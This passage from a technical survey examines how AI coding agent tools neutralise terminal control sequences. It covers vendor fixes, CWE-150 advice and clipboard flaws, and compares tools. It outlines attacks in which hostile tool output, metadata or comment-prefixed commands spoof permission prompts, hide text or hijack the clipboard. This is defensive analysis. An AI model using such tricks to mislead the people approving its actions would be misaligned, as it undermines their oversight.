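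Under CWE-150, the program that passes text on is responsible for neutralizing it. The entry advises developers to neutralize or strip escape codes before a language model's output reaches a terminal or another renderer. MITRE added this advice at the suggestion of Erick Galinkin of Nvidia. Developers can follow it by allowing only printable characters and selected whitespace, which MITRE rates as highly effective.

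MITRE's advice has one weak spot, which is that it gives the carriage return as an example of whitespace that a program might allow. This character moves the cursor back to the start of the line, so the text after it can overwrite what is already there. Leadbeater's fix for `kubectl` therefore makes carriage returns visible. But MITRE does tell developers to "be deliberate about what to allow", and most agent tools could allow new lines and tabs and treat a lone carriage return as suspicious.

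MITRE also suggests that developers remove escape codes from a model's vocabulary when they build its tokenizer, which divides text into tokens. MITRE thinks this is unlikely to make the model's answers worse, but rates its effectiveness as limited because the model might assemble a code from several tokens. The model could do this if the developers removed only the tokens for complete sequences and left one for the escape character itself.

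The main difficulty with CWE-150's approach is the number of programs that would have to filter their output. Fernandez (2024), in *escaping terminal control characters*, doubted that it "scales" to expect this of every application, even those unrelated to security. Fernandez also doubted that terminals could solve the problem without blocking legitimate output, and was not sure whom to blame.

Fernandez wrote in the week after a backdoor was discovered in xz, a widely used compression tool. People reviewing the history of the account behind the backdoor found that it had also changed libarchive, a library for reading archives, by replacing a printing function that filtered control characters with one that didn't. Solar Designer considered the change too minor for large-scale attacks and guessed that it was a test of whether a project would accept weaker security. Libarchive's developers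 reversed it.

Solar Designer replied to Fernandez that there was no established opinion on whether programs should filter untrusted text. On Linux, the standard tools filtered the names of files and running programs, but archive tools and package managers usually did not. Solar Designer thought that package managers in particular should start filtering, because they may print a package's contents before verifying its signature, while the package is still untrusted.

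The maintainers of xz soon wrote a filter, which had long been on their to-do list. One of them asked for comments because they weren't sure how much to filter, especially with Unicode. Other projects rely at least partly on warnings, which help only people who read them. For example, curl's *Known Risks* lists "Terminal output and escape sequences".

Fernandez's objection is much weaker for agent tools. A single agent tool may display the output of thousands of programs, so one filter covers all of them, including `cat`, which has to pass text on unchanged. The tool can give the next program the exact bytes and still neutralize the copy it shows to the user.

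Trail of Bits suggests putting its standard filtering libraries into MCP's software development kits, which developers use to connect agents to outside tools. This would protect users of agent tools whose developers have never thought about control sequences, and developers would not each have to write their own filter and make their own mistakes.

But the kit has no information about where the text is going. A tool might return a recorded terminal session that the agent has to save exactly, or text for a web page, where escape characters have no effect. A hostile server can also skip any filter on its own side, so the filtering has to happen on the agent tool's side. A neutralizing function that the agent tool calls when it displays text would be more useful than automatically filtering every message. It could also handle text that didn't come through MCP, such as folder names.

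Leadbeater argues on dgl.cx that terminals and the programs that print to them should both guard against untrusted data. Terminals handle such data even if programs ought to escape it, and programs should escape it in case the terminal has a flaw.

Solar Designer (2015) similarly argues in *Terminal escape sequences* that even a terminal that supports no dangerous commands has a parser, and that programs that print arbitrary bytes expose all of that parser to attack. Around the same time, someone found that displaying a certain file on FreeBSD's text console crashed the operating system.

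Sharing the responsibility can give each side an excuse to wait for the other, as the slow `kubectl` fix and Terminology's unfixed echoback suggest. Yet the iTerm2 flaw of 2026 supports Leadbeater's view, because a program that neutralized its output would have protected users until they had a fixed version of iTerm2. Having two layers is useful because they rarely fail at the same time, and a developer who controls only one can still improve it.

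### Barriers that users can add

Many programmers already work inside tmux or `screen` and may assume that the virtual screen protects their actual terminal. Leadbeater calls this a "false sense of security". Both programs have a sequence that passes its contents directly to the outer terminal. Since version 3.3, tmux has ignored this sequence by default, which provides some protection. Passthrough has legitimate uses, such as a script that lets users of the terminal hterm set their clipboard from inside a `screen` session.

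The settings of the two terminals can also interact badly. `screen` has an option to stop acting on C1 controls, but Felker warned that it then treats them as printable characters and passes them to the outer terminal. If that terminal still accepts them, the user is worse off. Felker wanted `screen` and tmux to offer an option to discard these characters.

Mosh, a program for remote login, provides a stronger barrier as a side effect of reducing delay on slow connections. It runs a terminal emulator on the server and sends the user's computer only the changes to the screen, not the original control sequences. Leadbeater describes this emulator as fully isolated from the user's terminal. But mosh protects only remote sessions, so it doesn't help when an agent runs on the user's own computer. It also reproduces misleading displays faithfully.

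Terminal settings can block risky sequences. A September 2015 message in Openwall's archive lists one user's xterm settings, which block sequences for fonts, titles and window operations and treat C1 controls as printable text. Anyone who copied the font setting was protected from the font flaw that Leadbeater published seven years later. foot has an option to disable clipboard access partly or completely. iTerm2 has an advanced option to disable "potentially insecure" sequences, which would have stopped some of the attacks that solid-snail found in 2023.

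These settings are an easy precaution for people who don't need the features. Leadbeater warns that some terminals also have options that do the reverse. For instance, rxvt-unicode has an option, useful only for testing, that restores insecure replies.

A shell can also guard against echoback by discarding terminal replies it didn't request. Readline, which handles typing in Bash, has a command to skip a CSI sequence, but the user has to assign it to the right key code. Leadbeater wrote similar functions for Zsh that also cover OSC and DCS sequences, although the one for DCS interferes with the Alt+P shortcut. If another program has already read the beginning of a reply, the shell will not recognise the rest and may still treat it as typing.

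All of these barriers depend on the user knowing about the problem. The developer of an agent tool can recommend them but can't assume that anyone has set them up.

### Separating instructions from text

A separate channel for instructions would make most of this filtering unnecessary. But GitHub found it hard to move its workflow commands out of the build log, even though it controlled the runner. Nobody has that control over terminals. Programs that colour their output, terminal emulators and remote-login tools would all have to adopt the new channel, and the old channel would have to keep working in the meantime.

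Kitty's developers have added more to the terminal's command language than most, but kitty's *Terminal protocol extensions* explicitly rejects a redesign. It states that the goal is not to "re-imagine" the TTY, the traditional name for the terminal device, which should continue to process text as a simple stream of bytes. The developers want to add as little to the terminal as possible so that others will find the extensions easy to adopt. This is practical, but the extensions include file transfer and desktop notifications, so programs can now request more through the same stream of text than they could on a VT100.

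An agent tool can separate instructions from text internally without a new standard. It can store each tool result, file name and model reply as plain data, keep its own colours and layout apart, and combine them only when it draws the screen. Because the outside text is still separate at that point, the tool can neutralize it before adding its own control sequences. Once everything has been joined into a single string, a filter can't reliably distinguish the tool's own sequences from those that came from outside.

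## How well agent tools neutralize output today

Several agent tools now neutralize some of what they display, but the public record covers only parts of each tool. For example, OpenAI has published a filter for Codex CLI's window titles, and Crush's developers have published one for tool results. Nobody seems to have tested several agent tools with the same control sequences, as Leadbeater did with terminals. Any assessment therefore has to rely on source code, release notes and advisories, which show what developers changed but seldom what they left unprotected.

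### What a tool should cover

MITRE advises developers to neutralize escape codes in a language model's output before it reaches a terminal. An agent tool needs to do this for four kinds of text:

- the model's replies
- tool results
- tool metadata
- outside values, such as folder names, that the tool inserts into its own control sequences

The filter also has to cover every family of control sequence. Protection should be on by default, since few users would know to switch it on. Tests matter because a later change can break the filter without anybody noticing. Documentation helps the tool's developers choose the right function when they add a new display.

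Some filters strip control sequences from a command's output before the model reads it. This can keep the model from copying them into files, but it doesn't protect the terminal if the tool shows the user the original output.

### Claude Code

In April 2025, Trail of Bits tested Claude Code 0.2.76 and found that it filtered neither tool descriptions nor tool output. Anthropic has since changed the program a great deal, and some of the changes make its display harder to fake.

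Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) describes a fix in Claude Code version 2.1.113, released on 17 April 2026. Previously, if a multi-line command began with a comment, the transcript did not show the whole command. The shell ignores comments, so a reassuring first line could mislead users about what the other lines did. Claude Code now shows the full command, which Anthropic describes as "closing a UI-spoofing vector". The spoof needed no control sequences, so filtering them out would not have prevented it.

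Two days earlier, version 2.1.110 had strengthened the "Open in editor" actions against command injection from untrusted file names. Windows Terminal had a similar flaw with directory names.

According to Anthropic, since 30 October 2026 users have been unable to approve an action from the list of recently blocked actions if they can't read it in full, for example because it doesn't fit in the terminal window. This is a good rule for permission requests generally, because approval means little if part of the request is hidden. However, it doesn't help if a control sequence has changed the part the user sees.

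Claude Code also makes web addresses clickable in replies, command output and MCP results. In April, Anthropic fixed a bug that broke addresses when they wrapped onto a second line, and another that garbled output from commands that print their own file links. These entries show that Claude Code handles links in outside text, but not how it cleans the addresses. Setting `FORCE_HYPERLINK=false` turned links on instead of off until Anthropic fixed it on 30 October.

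In November, Anthropic changed how the VS Code extension handles links in Claude's replies. If a link points to a Claude sign-in, connector or API address, the extension now shows the address as text instead of opening it in the browser.

These changes don't establish that Claude Code now neutralizes control sequences in general. It may do so anyway, because release notes leave out many small fixes and Anthropic's online version collapses the longer lists. Although the 2025 test is strong evidence about one early version, it is weak evidence about the current one.

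### Codex CLI

The best-documented filter in Codex CLI protects the window title. Users with several sessions open could not tell them apart, so OpenAI added a `/title` command that lets them choose what each title shows. By default, the title shows the project name and, while Codex is working, a small animation.

OpenAI's *feat(tui): add /title terminal title configuration (#12334)* treats all of this text as untrusted, because it can come from the model, the conversation's name, a folder path or the settings file. Before writing a title, Codex does the following:

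1. It reduces each run of spaces, tabs and new lines to a single space.
2. It removes every control character, including the C1 controls.
3. It removes a list of invisible characters and characters that change the direction of text.
4. It cuts the title off after 240 characters.

Codex adds its own control sequence around the title only after filtering it, which is the right order. If the filter leaves no visible text, Codex writes no title. The tests include the escape character, the bell, two C1 controls and several characters used in Trojan Source attacks.

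Codex also does not try to read and restore the terminal's previous title. OpenAI's reason is that doing so doesn't work across terminals, but this also means Codex doesn't need title reporting, the feature behind the echobacks of 2003.

Codex also builds outside text into its own sequences when it renders links. *feat(tui): add OSC 8 web links to rich content* (fcoury-oai, 2026) was written to keep long addresses in tables clickable when they wrapped over several rows. OpenAI merged the change on 27 May 2026 and lists it in the notes for version 0.136.0.

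*Codex CLI v0.150.0 TUI Ergonomics* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that version 0.150.0 went further. Codex makes a link only if the address begins with `http` or `https`, and it sanitizes the text it sends to the terminal. If the terminal supports OSC 8, the user sees only the link's label. Otherwise Codex prints the full address as before.

Restricting links to web addresses deals with the special link types that the OSC 8 specification warns about. But hiding the address makes an unexpected site or private data in it harder to notice, because the user now has to hover over the link to see it. People with an older terminal get a less convenient display, but they can see the address without hovering.

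OpenAI's *oai-codex-ansi-escape* (2025) provides functions that convert text containing colour codes into styled lines. Codex can then draw these lines with its own codes, much as a program with a virtual screen does. The description of the functions doesn't specify which text Codex passes through them, so they are only partial evidence that Codex neutralizes tool results. Colours that survive the conversion could still hide words.

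Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex Improper Neutralization of Control Sequences Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) describes an attack that runs code when a user opens a hostile folder (CVE-2026-19591). The flaw concerns the arguments that Codex gives to Git commands, not text on the screen, as its name might suggest. OpenAI has fixed it.

Codex had reached version 0.169.1 by 18 November 2026, according to Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026). The title and link filters may have become stronger or weaker since OpenAI introduced them.

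### Crush

The developers of Crush, Charm's terminal coding agent, chose to show control sequences in tool results as visible text. The change is credited to Hoxha in *Merge pull request #176 from charmbracelet/escape-sequences*.

Crush parses each line to work out how many columns each piece of text will occupy. It prints a piece unchanged if it occupies at least one column. It spells out zero-width pieces, such as colour commands and zero bytes, in a faint style, so the code for red appears as `\x1b[31m`.

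Unlike a list of forbidden sequences, this approach doesn't require the developers to think of every dangerous command in advance, because any sequence the parser recognises becomes visible. The faint style also lets the reader distinguish a real control character from text that spells one out, which plain caret notation can't do.

The first version would have shown a code at the end of every line in Windows text files, because those lines end with a carriage return and a line feed. In the final version, Crush converts each pair to an ordinary new line before it looks for control characters. It still shows a carriage return by itself as a code, so later text can't overwrite the line.

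Crush's six tests cover colour sequences, two single control characters and Japanese text. None contains an OSC sequence, a device string or a C1 control. The parser should handle these too, but no test would fail if it stopped doing so.

In *fix(tui): escape ANSI escape sequences and control characters in tool call content*, Bagabas says the change is meant to help content display correctly and be easier to read, so security does not seem to have been the main motive. The change covers plain text and code that tools return, but doesn't alter how Crush displays the model's replies or the names of tools.

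### OpenClaw

OpenClaw has the opposite record, since its published fix covers tool titles but not tool results.

If OpenClaw's version numbers are dates, as they appear to be, the flaw in its approval prompts existed for about six weeks before the advisory that OSV reproduces. The advisory mentions no tests and gives no information about the model's replies, so a user can conclude only that this flaw is fixed.

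### AtomCode and VT Code

Among the smaller tools, AtomCode has an unusually clear policy on which text may use colour. Docs.rs' *atomcode-tuix 4.23.1* contains two versions of AtomCode's filter. The strict version, used for the model's replies, removes colours along with everything else it filters. AtomCode uses the other version, which keeps colours and text styles, only for messages it writes itself, such as a setup report.

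The developers don't allow colours in a model's text because faint or black-on-black text can hide words, and a green tick next to a false statement can look like a message from the program. The rule is sensible given Trail of Bits' test, though many tools treat colours as harmless.

Both versions remove entire CSI and OSC sequences, C1 controls, and all single control characters except tabs, new lines and carriage returns. They remove only the escape character from a device control string, which leaves the rest as untidy visible text but stops the terminal from executing it.

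AtomCode deliberately preserves carriage returns, and its tests check that it does. This is its weak point, though whether a carriage return can cover up text depends on how the rest of the interface draws the line. Crush's treatment is safer because it doesn't depend on how the line is drawn.

AtomCode has 13 tests for these functions. One checks that they remove a request for the cursor's position, so the developers evidently considered replies from the terminal as well as misleading displays. Under the policy, developers should also use the strict version for any other untrusted text, which would include tool results and metadata. The filter's file doesn't show whether every display follows that rule.

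VT Code, another coding agent written in Rust, also has functions that strip control sequences. In the source code on Docs.rs, they copy text up to the next escape character and then skip the whole sequence. If the text ends in the middle of a sequence, they discard the unfinished part. It isn't clear from these functions alone which parts of the interface use them.

### Warp's clipboard flaw

Warp is both a terminal and an agent tool, so its developers control both layers of defence. Until May 2026, Warp let any text on the screen read or replace the user's clipboard. *When Terminal Output Owns Your Clipboard* (Pelaseyed, 2026) describes this flaw, CVE-2026-48725, which has a severity score of 8.1.

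Warp accepted OSC 52 requests to read and write the clipboard without asking the user, and it had no setting that refused them by default. This made it more permissive than any terminal in terminfo.dev's comparison of defaults. The affected versions go back to April 2021, so the flaw lasted about five years.

Pelaseyed considers reading the clipboard more serious than replacing it and names only one condition for the attack, that the user views text from the attacker.

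That is enough to replace the clipboard, but reading the clipboard also requires a hostile server or local program to receive the terminal's answer. The high score therefore fits the risk to a user who connects to a hostile machine better than the risk to one whose agent has opened a hostile web page.

Pelaseyed's team at the company Superagent confirmed the flaw by having an AI system run Warp on a Mac. The system installed the application, displayed the prepared text and detected that the clipboard had changed. According to Pelaseyed, reading the source code or testing the network would not have been enough, because the behaviour appears only while the program is running.

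Warp's fixed version, v0.2026.05.06.15.42.stable_01, has a new setting for OSC 52 that denies access by default. Users of older versions have no reliable workaround and need to update. The new default makes Warp as strict as xterm and Apple's Terminal, but less convenient for people who use tmux or a text editor on a remote machine.

The advisory classifies the flaw as "Incorrect Default Permissions" (CWE-276). Warp had implemented a documented feature but mistakenly let any text trigger it. Agents make that mistake more serious because they add new sources of text. Anything the model wrote, or relayed from a tool or web page, had the same clipboard access as the user's own editor.

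Pelaseyed advises developers to require explicit consent for clipboard access and to strip OSC 52 from text that their tools pass on. An agent tool that runs inside a terminal made by another developer can follow only the second recommendation.

### Programs and servers that agents read from

Agents often run ordinary command-line programs. These programs can also filter outside text before it reaches the agent tool, but some still print it unfiltered. OSV's *GO-2026-5335* (2026) records this flaw in GitHub CLI, whose `gh run view` command printed control sequences from build logs. GitHub CLI is a general tool for working with GitHub and is separate from the agent GitHub Copilot CLI.

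Google Workspace also has a command-line tool that agents can use to handle email and documents. The tool's existing checks covered mainly ASCII control characters. A change proposed in March (Google Workspace, 2026) would extend them to characters that are invisible or reverse the direction of text.

However, this proposal concerns the tool's input, such as the values an agent supplies with a command. It could stop a manipulated agent from passing on a deceptive file name. It would not neutralize a stranger's email when the tool prints it, and an outsider is more likely to attack through such an email.

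Some MCP servers clean their results before sending them. *Output Sanitization*, by the security company Zscaler, describes a filter that is on by default in the company's MCP server and has 46 tests. The filter removes invisible characters, sanitizes HTML and markdown, and handles code blocks made to look like they contain system instructions. It cleans nested lists and records as well as single strings.

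Zscaler's filter mainly defends against prompt injection and markdown, and the examples in its documentation include no terminal sequences. It shows that a server can reasonably protect several kinds of display at once, but an agent tool still needs its own filter.

The MCP specification still did not require such filtering at the end of March 2026. It is unclear whether later versions of the specification or its software kits have added any, so developers cannot safely assume that a kit filters anything.

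Interface libraries may be a better place for a shared filter because the text they handle is going to a terminal. Docs.rs' *ftui_render/sanitize.rs* describes part of a terminal interface library that sanitizes untrusted text by default, including logs, tool output and text streamed from a language model. The filter is meant to prevent fake prompts, hidden text, misleading titles, lasting changes to colours and requests that make the terminal reveal data. Such a default protects even developers who don't know about the problem.

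### The record compared

In the table, "unclear" means that the source code, release notes and advisories described above don't settle the question. The tool may still have protection.

| Tool | Model's replies | Tool results | Tool metadata | Values in its own sequences | Families covered | Published tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Unclear | Raw in 0.2.76 (April 2025); unclear since | Raw in 0.2.76 (April 2025); unclear since | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
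| Codex CLI | Filtered in titles; otherwise unclear | Conversion to styled text exists; its use is unclear | Unclear | Filtered in titles and, by 0.150.0, web links | All, in titles | Yes, for titles |
| Crush, pull request 176 (undated) | Unclear | Shown with visible codes | Unclear | Unclear | All that its parser recognises | Six, for CSI and single characters |
| OpenClaw, 2026.3.28 (March 2026) | Unclear | Unclear | Tool titles filtered | Unclear | CSI; others unclear | Unclear |
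| AtomCode 4.23.1 (undated) | Filtered, colours included | Policy requires filtering; use unclear | Policy requires filtering; use unclear | Unclear | All, but keeps carriage returns | 13 |
| VT Code (undated) | Unclear | Stripping functions exist; their use is unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Warp (May 2026) | Clipboard access denied | Clipboard access denied | Clipboard access denied | Unclear | OSC 52; others unclear | Unclear |

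This comparison omits Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot CLI because their records were not checked. Their absence is not evidence of how well or badly they neutralize output.

There is no clear public evidence that any tool in the table has protection for all four kinds of text. AtomCode comes closest, judging by its stated policy, which covers all untrusted text. Codex has the most careful filter for a single feature, and Crush has the most informative display for tool results because the user can see that a sequence was there.

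Developers most often handle CSI sequences, which include the colours and cursor movements that garble a display even without an attack. Bagabas's reason for the change in Crush suggests that developers fix garbled output because it annoys users every day, regardless of any security benefit. A clipboard write is easier to overlook because it leaves the display looking normal.

Tool metadata is the least documented area, and only OpenClaw has a published fix specifically for it. This gap is worrying because metadata can appear in permission requests, where users most depend on accurate text. Links are also a weak area, because a filter for control characters doesn't check where a link leads.

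### Before or after an outside report

Some developers added protection before anyone had published an attack on the feature. OpenAI added Codex's title filter with the `/title` command and cited CWE-150 and the Trojan Source research. Crush's developers improved its display without mentioning an attack. AtomCode's developers described possible attacks in their source code, but the code doesn't show whether they were responding to a report.

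In other cases the fix came with a vulnerability report or advisory. Katriel Moses reported the link flaw in the Claude HUD plugin before its developer fixed it. The flaws in OpenClaw and Warp received CVE numbers, although it is unclear from their advisories whether an outsider or the developers noticed the problem first. Anthropic likewise credited nobody in the short note about multi-line commands.

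These few cases suggest that developers neutralize output better when they add a new feature with a clear boundary, such as a title, than when they must revisit every place where an existing program prints text. A likely reason is that a title feature has one function that writes to the terminal, whereas a permission request may combine text from the model, a tool and the file system.

### How much the comparison can support

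The public record is biased towards open source tools. Anybody can read AtomCode's filter and count its tests, but a company might have an equally good filter in a closed source program and never mention it. The smaller tools appear here partly because their developers documented a filter, so they are not representative of small tools in general.

OpenClaw and Warp have each had a known vulnerability fixed, but the published advisories make them look worse than a tool that nobody has examined. A tool without a CVE may be safe, or researchers may not have looked at it.

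Even a good source-code review can miss a display that bypasses the filter. Superagent's work on Warp shows why it is useful to test the finished program. To compare tools properly, a tester would send harmless probes through each of the four kinds of text, with default settings, and record what reaches the terminal. The tester would also need to check saved sessions and permission requests, which may use different code from the main conversation.

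Leadbeater's colour code can serve as a first check, but not a conclusive one. Red text may mean that the tool passed the sequence on, or that it recognised the colour and redrew it safely. Plain text shows only that the tool handles colours, not that it blocks clipboard writes or links. A tester would need to capture the characters the tool sends to the terminal.

The results would also become outdated quickly. Anthropic listed ten releases of Claude Code between 10 and 18 April 2026. A published comparison would be most useful if developers could run the same tests automatically before each release, because a filter that worked in one version may not cover a display added in the next.
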